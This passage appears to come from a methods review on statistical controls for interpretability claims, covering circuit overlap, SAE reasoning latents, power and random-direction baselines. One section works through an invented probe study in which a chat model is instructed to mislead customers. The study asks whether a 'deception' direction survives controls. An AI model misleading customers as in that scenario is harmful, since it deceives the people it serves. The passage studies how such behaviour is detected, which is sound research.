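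The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes how Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested this law and two others in 2017. They shuffled the texts across periods, which removes any real change over time but preserves each word's frequency. All three laws reappeared in the shuffled corpus. They also proved that, for vectors built from word counts, the average cosine distance between two samples of the same word falls as the word's frequency rises.

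Frequency explained 8 per cent more of the variance in the real corpus than in the shuffled one, and Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the effect might be real but much smaller than reported. *Word Embeddings* (2020) later argued that unstable vectors caused much of the problem. After averaging vectors over several aligned samples, it found clearly different results for the real and shuffled corpora.

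Shuffling does not always expose a frequency effect, however. *A Wind of Change* (2019) tested how well word vectors reproduce human rankings of differences in meaning. For changes over time, shuffling sentences between the two corpora reduced the correlation from 0.816 to 0.180, as it should. For differences between general and cooking texts, the correlation of 0.767 remained stable after shuffling. The words that people ranked as most different also tended to differ in frequency, and shuffling preserved those frequency differences. Reducing every target word to about 50 occurrences in each corpus removed them, and this correlation fell too.

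### Circuits for common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues reversed the method by varying frequency and holding the task fixed. They wanted to find out whether frequency alone could make a model appear to use different mechanisms. They studied *circuits*, small subsets of a network's connections that can perform a task almost as well as the whole network. When two circuits share few connections, researchers often conclude that the model solves the two tasks in different ways.

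Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. A prompt contains five random words, then a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The words' meanings don't matter, so the same procedure works for "house" and "quaint". The researchers used four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency in the Pile. A band of even rarer words had too few suitable members for this matching, so they analysed it separately.

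ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. Running it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three independent samples per condition, produced 75 circuits. The cut-off for discarding a connection was set on the control condition, so it could not favour a particular band.

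The circuits differed by band. The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits, meaning the connections they share as a fraction of all connections in either. It also shows how accurately each circuit copied words from its own condition and from the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
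| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits extracted from different words in the same frequency band overlap by only 0.39. A circuit for common words and one for rare words overlap by 0.37, which without the same-band comparison could easily be mistaken for evidence of two mechanisms. Frequency does make a reliable difference, since the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, but repeating the extraction on new words from the same band changes the circuit far more. Circuits from one band still worked almost as well on the others.

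Transfer also depended on direction, which these averages do not show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands copied 92 per cent of words from the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands copied 72 per cent of the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were also somewhat larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word ones, which suggests that copying rare words needs more of the same machinery. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

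### Why different circuits did not mean different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each circuit from its model to test whether its connections were necessary. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a per cent in the rest. Connections selected in only one condition recovered none of the accuracy by themselves, and just 1 to 2 per cent of them recurred in all three samples from their band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. The most widely shared part contained a disproportionate number of the attention heads that earlier research had linked to copying.

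They attribute this to redundancy. If a signal can reach the output by several routes, ACDC can discard any one of them without much loss, and each removal makes the remaining routes more important. Small differences between inputs then determine which route ACDC keeps. The band-specific connections also ranked near or beyond the cut-off on an independent measure of importance, as we would expect if ACDC had selected them almost arbitrarily.

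They also measured how much adding a circuit's less widely shared connections to the common core improved performance. The improvement on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent as large as on the circuit's own band. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They describe the added connections as specific to one band, but in every model the improvement equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections probably include some that several bands share. Those would be expected to help the other bands too. The accuracy of whole circuits, in the table above, doesn't depend on how the added connections are defined.

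The circuits had a small advantage on their own frequency band, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their method of disabling connections, because it was no longer significant when they replaced the signals with zeros or averages. But zeros left the three larger models near chance, where no advantage could appear. With averages, the estimated advantage in those three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant. The circuits may therefore still specialise slightly by frequency.

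In the interchange test, they took the activation at the last position of one prompt and put it into the model's run on another. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the first prompt's answer. For models above 70 million parameters, swaps succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, almost regardless of whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which in the three smallest models was the last one. By that layer the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so a swap would transfer the answer even if the model had computed it differently for the two bands. The success of whole circuits on other bands is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

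As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. Six networks learned both rules, and a separate test showed that they relied on different components for each. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can detect two separate mechanisms, but the control doesn't show that it would detect two that partly overlap.

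Frequency did have one clear effect on processing. In logit-lens readings of intermediate layers, predictions settled later for rare words, at 78 to 90 per cent of the model's depth, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common ones. A probe at a fixed layer could therefore find an answer for common words and miss it for rare ones, even if the model handles both in the same way.

### Latents that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

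Some models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, often using words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Several research groups have looked for SAE latents that represent the reasoning itself, usually by *contrastive selection*, which compares each latent's activations on reasoning text and other text and keeps the latents with the largest differences. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to its typical vocabulary.

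They used 1,000 passages from each of two collections of reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web text. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in every passage, then divided the difference between the reasoning and web-text averages by the standard deviation (Cohen's d). They kept the top 100 latents for each combination of model, layer and collection. Average values of d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so these latents distinguished reasoning from web text. But one collection consisted of difficult maths problems, so a latent for mathematical language could also have been selected.

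Ma and colleagues next used *token injection*. They identified the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A latent for reasoning should not respond much to this, because adding "wait" to a description of a coffee machine doesn't turn it into reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents responded, depending on the combination. Over the 14 combinations of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models in their main results, 1,036 of 1,400 latents (74 per cent) responded, 614 of them with a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

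The lower figure of 44 per cent is safer. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response, another case of reporting the best of many results. Chance may therefore explain some of the small effects, but it can't explain the large ones.

Token injection is a lexical control closely related to frequency matching. It addresses a frequency problem, since "wait" is far more common in written-out reasoning than in web text. But a frequency-matched baseline would compare "wait" with other words that are equally common overall, and a latent that detects only "wait" would easily pass that test. Injection instead tests the latent's response to the particular words. The two controls could be combined by also inserting equally common words that don't activate the latent, which would show how much of the response comes from disrupting the passage.

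For latents that did not respond to injected tokens, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, to search for counterexamples. They gave it passages that activated the latent, and it proposed what the latent detects and wrote two kinds of test. The first was non-reasoning text that fits the proposed pattern, which counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the latent, which counted if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

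They examined 248 latents in this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". But the criteria were deliberately strict, and a determined search may find three exceptions to almost any description. Running the same search on latents with an uncontroversial meaning, such as one that responds to French text, would show how much the result depends on the criteria.

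Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such failures. SAE training penalises the total activation of the latents, so representing a small contribution may increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation is the sum of one fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a varied part spread over many directions. When the directions are at right angles, the best strength for each latent is its true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative, where λ is the size of the penalty. For example, if the cue has strength 1 and the varied part has strength 0.05 in each of 400 directions, both parts have the same total squared length, since 400 × 0.05² = 1. With λ at 0.4, the cue is reduced to 0.8, while every piece of the varied part is set to zero because it is smaller than λ/2 = 0.2. The model leaves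 out most of what happens in real SAE training, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their tests.

A small steering experiment is harder to interpret. Amplifying three of the top-ranked latents in Gemma-3-12B never improved its accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Ma and colleagues describe the effects as minimal changes or slight degradations, but amplifying one latent reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

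The results count against the claim that any of the latents tested represents reasoning by itself. They don't show that the models lack representations of reasoning, which could be spread over many latents or stored nonlinearly. Ma and colleagues also stress that certain words and reasoning often occur together. A model that writes "wait" may be about to correct a mistake, and a latent that detects the word could help start the correction. Token injection can't rule this out, because it tests what activates a latent, not what the latent does afterwards. A direct test would be to delete the latent just after the model writes "wait" and count how often the model still corrects its mistake.

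## Reading several controls together, and when a control misleads

Each control tests one rival explanation, but most findings have several. An invented example shows how a claim changes as an analyst applies all three controls.

### One claim through three controls

Suppose a chat model plays a salesperson and answers 400 customers' questions. For 200 of the questions, picked at random, the prompt tells it to mislead the customer. A researcher averages the activations over each answer and fits a probe at each of the model's 32 layers. The best probe has a held-out AUROC of 0.88, and the researcher claims that the model has a direction that represents deception.

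The researcher tests chance first, because if chance can produce the score, no other explanation is needed. In each of 999 shuffles, the researcher permutes the labels across whole answers, trains a new probe on every layer and keeps the best score. These scores average 0.55 and the highest is 0.63, below the real score, so p = 1/1,000. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the labels could correlate with many things besides deception. The result so far supports only the claim that *something in the activations differs between misleading and honest answers*.

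Next, the researcher runs the same prompts and answers through 20 copies of the network with random weights. Their best scores average 0.71, and none exceeds 0.74. On average, the untrained networks therefore achieve 0.21 of the trained model's 0.38 advantage over guessing. The researcher then runs the same texts through a second trained model, from another developer. This model didn't write the answers, so it can't be deceiving anyone, but its AUROC is still 0.86. The 90 per cent interval for the difference between the two trained models runs from −0.005 to 0.045, within the margin of 0.05 that the researcher set beforehand. The researcher can now claim only that trained language models carry information that separates these misleading answers from the honest ones, whoever wrote them.

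The misleading answers also contain rarer words, such as the names of invented product features. The researcher tries to pair each misleading answer with an honest one whose words are about equally common, finds matches for 130 of the 200, and repeats every earlier analysis on those pairs.

| Best AUROC over 32 layers | All 400 answers | 130 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | 0.88 | 0.76 |
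| Model that only read them | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random networks, average | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Matching narrows the trained model's lead over the random networks from 0.17 to 0.12. Part of that drop could come from using fewer answers, which the researcher can check by discarding 70 answers of each kind at random instead of matching them. The results still support the claim that trained models separate misleading from honest answers moderately well, and somewhat better than random networks do, when both kinds of answer use equally common words.

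Repeating the earlier controls on the matched pairs mattered. Compared only with guessing, 0.76 would have looked like a comfortable pass.

Even the final claim has an untested alternative explanation. Every misleading answer followed an instruction to mislead, so the probe may be detecting the instruction, as Kumar's probes may have done. To test this, the researcher needs cases in which the model disobeys the instruction, or misleads without being told to.

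### Too little power

A finding can also fail a control because the test had too little *power*, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems that write software, recommends reporting the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect a test can detect with a chosen power. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, this is about 2.8 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 48 tests raises it to about 4.1 standard errors, so detecting an effect of the same size with the same power takes more than twice as many independent examples.

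In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) ran 48 such tests on how language models represent emotions. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes, each conveying one of eight emotions without naming it. In one grief scene, a table is set for two and one plate stays untouched. Each emotion had 12 scenes across three topics, which for grief were bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

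Probes distinguished the eight emotions with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, but they could have done this partly by detecting topics. Probes trained on other texts, which did name emotions, still scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes, which makes topic a less likely explanation, although those texts may have covered similar events. Keeman therefore tested directly whether scenes about the same emotion but different topics had more similar activations than scenes about different emotions. Across eight emotions and six models, no result remained significant after FDR correction.

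In Keeman's simulations, the tests had 80 per cent power to detect a gap in cosine similarity of 0.009 or more. Most observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005, for which Keeman estimates a power of roughly 20 to 40 per cent. Keeman rightly does not treat the null results as evidence of absence. But power computed from the observed gaps adds little to the p-values, because a small gap both raises the p-value and lowers the estimated power. It is more useful to ask how large a gap the claim predicts and whether the test could have detected it.

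Keeman suggests that three times as many scenes would be enough. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, tripling the number of scenes lowers the detectable gap from 0.009 to about 0.005. That would be enough to detect the largest of the typical gaps, but detecting a gap of 0.001 would require about 81 times the original number of scenes.

The two lowest p-values were both for grief, 0.006 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.004 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. After correction both became 0.144, because 0.006 is the second smallest of 48 and 0.006 × 48/2 = 0.144. If Keeman had predicted an effect for grief alone, only six tests would have needed correction and both results would have remained significant. Anyone who makes that prediction now has to test it on new scenes.

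The Llama result also casts doubt on the power estimate. Its gap was 0.154, 17 times the supposedly detectable gap of 0.009, yet p was no lower than 0.006. The test would probably have missed a gap of 0.009 in that model. Similarities evidently vary much more in some models than in others, so one power estimate can't apply to all six.

A positive control shows that a test can detect the control's effect, which may be far larger than the one under study. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio that includes physiological recordings, found a null result when it analysed individual participants, and its positive controls passed. Only a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The study recommends computing power from the variation in the actual measurements, because using a nominal effect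 size can make the estimate of the required sample wrong by a factor of ten.

Researchers can do this calculation before they use any compute. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own output, leaves out a comparison on another model because it would have yielded 60 to 90 informative events per condition, and the audit needed 249. The paper reports the gap as a limitation.

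### When the positive control fails

More data can't help if the measurement can't detect the property at all. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a case from research on why models refuse requests. The question was whether the direction that separates refusal from compliance in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace" derived from texts about moral matters. The measure was the share of a direction's length that falls inside the subspace.

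As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one known moral direction at a time and measured it in the same way as the refusal direction. At the last token before the model's answer, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Even real moral directions failed the test, so a low score for the refusal direction at that token would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

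The cause was that activations at that token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the *participation ratio*,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one of the activations' principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR = k. Here it was 14.7. In a space of about 15 equally important dimensions, a random direction typically has √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length in any three-dimensional subspace, compared with about 0.03 in a space of 4,096. The moral directions thus scored about the same as typical random ones. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as falling below the random directions, but that is true only of the 95 per cent mark.

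A positive control can also expose a fault in an intervention's design. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores a skill described in its prompt. The researcher runs the model with and without the description, then copies middle-layer activations from the first run into the second at the positions where both prompts contain the same text. The skill doesn't transfer, which might suggest that the model stores it elsewhere.

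The researcher then tries the same procedure on a case with a known answer. Gurnee and colleagues could redirect a model's answers from one country to another by swapping the countries' components in its activations. If one prompt mentions China early on and another mentions France, copying activations from the first prompt into the second only at the later, shared words may leave the answer unchanged. The model can still attend to "France" at its original position, which the procedure didn't alter. The procedure also skipped the part of the prompt that described the skill. If the country test fails too, both failures have the same cause, and the result for the skill is uninformative.

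Sometimes the test statistic is the same whether or not the claim is true. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested linear maps meant to translate one model's activations into another's. It accepted a map if either its predictions of held-out activations or the CKA between the two models was good enough. But CKA compares only the two models' activations, so it doesn't depend on the map. Adding a random rotation to a map ruined its predictions but left CKA unchanged. In Pythia models, the rule accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong maps. A stricter test made a small change in one model, carried it through the map and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. It rejected all the wrong maps and accepted the correct one in all four settings.

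*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims about models' explanations of themselves. It rightly holds that a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because the result covers one intervention, at one site and strength, with one way of reading the outcome.

### Random removals that remove too little

A control that is too easy produces the opposite error, because a false claim can pass it. This often happens when researchers delete a direction from a model's activations and compare the damage with the damage from deleting a random direction.

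*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction associated with answers that derail. In two sets of 50 answers, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed. The random deletion had some effect, since it changed the text of 42 answers in the first set and 44 in the second, but it may still have removed much less of the activation than the other deletion did. The two directions had the same length, but that doesn't make the deletions equal in size, because a deletion removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, regardless of the direction's length.

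Deleting a learned direction can remove much more variance than deleting a random one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for between 1.63 and 4.82 per cent of the activations' variance across five sets of representations, while random directions accounted for between 0.049 and 0.259 per cent on average. Deleting the learned direction therefore removed at least six times as much variance, regardless of what the direction represented.

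Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this difference. They derived directions for eight emotions, including joy and disgust, in two small Qwen2.5 models and deleted them while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative. Each direction contrasts one emotion with the average of the other seven, so together they span only seven dimensions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those dimensions, the intervention is

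h′ = h − βQQᵀh

where β is the fraction removed. On 600 tweets from the TweetEval collection, full removal (β = 1) lowered accuracy by 9.33 percentage points in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 9.67 points in the one with 3 billion. Removing seven random dimensions cost 0.78 and 0.46 points.

But the emotion removal also changed the activations more. Khan and colleagues measured each change by its *energy*, the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the activation. In the smaller model, the energy was 4.66 per cent for the emotion removal and 0.77 per cent for the random removal. In the larger model, it was 8.10 and 0.35 per cent. The imbalance was predictable, because seven random dimensions out of 896 should hold only about 0.78 per cent of the energy.

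They then chose β separately for each text so that both removals had the same energy. Energy grows with β², so β had to be around √(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger. They also ran the matched comparison on 600 film-review sentences from SST-2.

| Model | Texts | Extra loss compared with random removal, points (95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | TweetEval | 2.39 (1.21 to 3.67) | .002 |
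| 3B | TweetEval | 1.10 (0.22 to 2.05) | .042 |
| 0.5B | SST-2 | 0.66 (−0.10 to 1.49) | .298 |
| 3B | SST-2 | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.09) | .110 |

The p-values use the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. There were eight tests because Khan and colleagues also tried a version of the directions from which they had removed the main pattern of neutral text. That version likewise passed on tweets and failed on film reviews.

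Deleting emotion directions hurt performance on tweets more than an equally large random deletion did. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, where the intervals include zero once they are widened to cover all eight tests. Khan and colleagues had also inspected these tweets in earlier experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory. Neither loss on the SST-2 film reviews remained significant after correction, but both intervals are compatible with an extra loss of one point, so the results don't rule out an effect there.

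Before matching, the extra losses on tweets were 8.55 and 9.21 points. Matching reduced the emotion removal to a fraction of its full strength, which would shrink a real effect too, so the smaller losses after matching don't show that most of the original loss was an artefact. Enlarging the random removal instead would have tested full removal. In the smaller model, about 42 random dimensions hold 4.66 per cent of the energy.

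### Random directions of the wrong kind

Two changes to an activation can be the same size but differ in how likely they are to affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined the puzzling result that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than a random change of the same length. Earlier work had called the SAE's errors pathological.

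The random changes in that comparison were *isotropic*, meaning every direction was equally likely. But the model is more sensitive to changes along the directions in which real activations vary most. Lee and Heimersheim generated artificial activations with the covariance of real ones and used the difference between two of them as the random direction. These changes generally affected the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied between layers. Much of the apparent pathology had therefore come from comparing the errors with isotropic changes, which affect the predictions less.

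Khan and colleagues also used isotropic random dimensions, so their matched comparison may still favour the emotion directions. The emotion dimensions also contained 57 to 59 per cent of the squared length of a direction that separates positive from negative tweets. Deleting them may therefore have hurt accuracy just by removing sentiment information, so Khan and colleagues don't claim a specifically emotional mechanism.

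However, matching the covariance can make a control nearly impossible to pass. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension held 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, so random directions with the same covariance nearly all pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between two such directions was 0.995, which even two closely related concepts would rarely exceed. Failing a control is uninformative when its null distribution is this close to the measure's maximum. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 and made the test better at telling directions apart.

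### How serious the problem is

Researchers disagree about what such errors mean for the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) takes the stricter view, consistent with the dead salmon argument that explanations are estimates. It warns that relying on unstable circuit discovery results could give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety, and calls for statistical robustness as interpretability enters safety audits and regulation.

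Potts (2025) is more relaxed in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, although the essay is mainly a reply to people who doubt that interpretability is possible or useful. Potts considers scepticism healthy but warns against dismissing whole areas, since people once regarded neural networks as a dead end. Potts would rather assess the work claim by claim, and wants wild exploratory experiments to continue alongside deeper theory. On this view, a mixture of good and bad results is normal for a working field.

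For exploratory work, Potts's attitude seems right. A mistaken hypothesis does little harm if researchers present it as a hypothesis and someone tests it later. But assessing claims one at a time requires controls, because readers can judge little from a measurement without them. When a finding is meant to show that a model is safe, the stricter standard is hard to avoid. Potts sees no clear case yet in which interpretability has made AI safer, and would rely on adversarial tests of behaviour for near-term risk assessments.

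Published failures can't show how common false findings are, because researchers tend to test claims that are prominent or already look doubtful. A fair estimate would require running the missing controls on a random sample of published findings.

### What to report

Readers can judge a study's controls only if the study states:

- the claim, the test statistic and the result that would have counted against the claim, with a note of which choices came before the data;
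- everything the analysis searched, including discarded prompts, layers and models;
- for a permutation null, which items swapped labels, within which groups, which steps each shuffle repeated, the number of shuffles and where the null distribution was centred;
- for control models, what each one preserves, how many random copies the study used and the margin for calling two readings equal;
- for a frequency-matched baseline, the corpus, the remaining imbalance and the share of items without a match, along with any reason to think that matching removed part of the effect itself;
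- for an intervention, how much the tested edit and the control edit each changed the activations, and whether the control edit changed the output at all;
- the result of a positive control that used the same code, layer and token position;
- the smallest effect that the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, after any correction for multiple tests.
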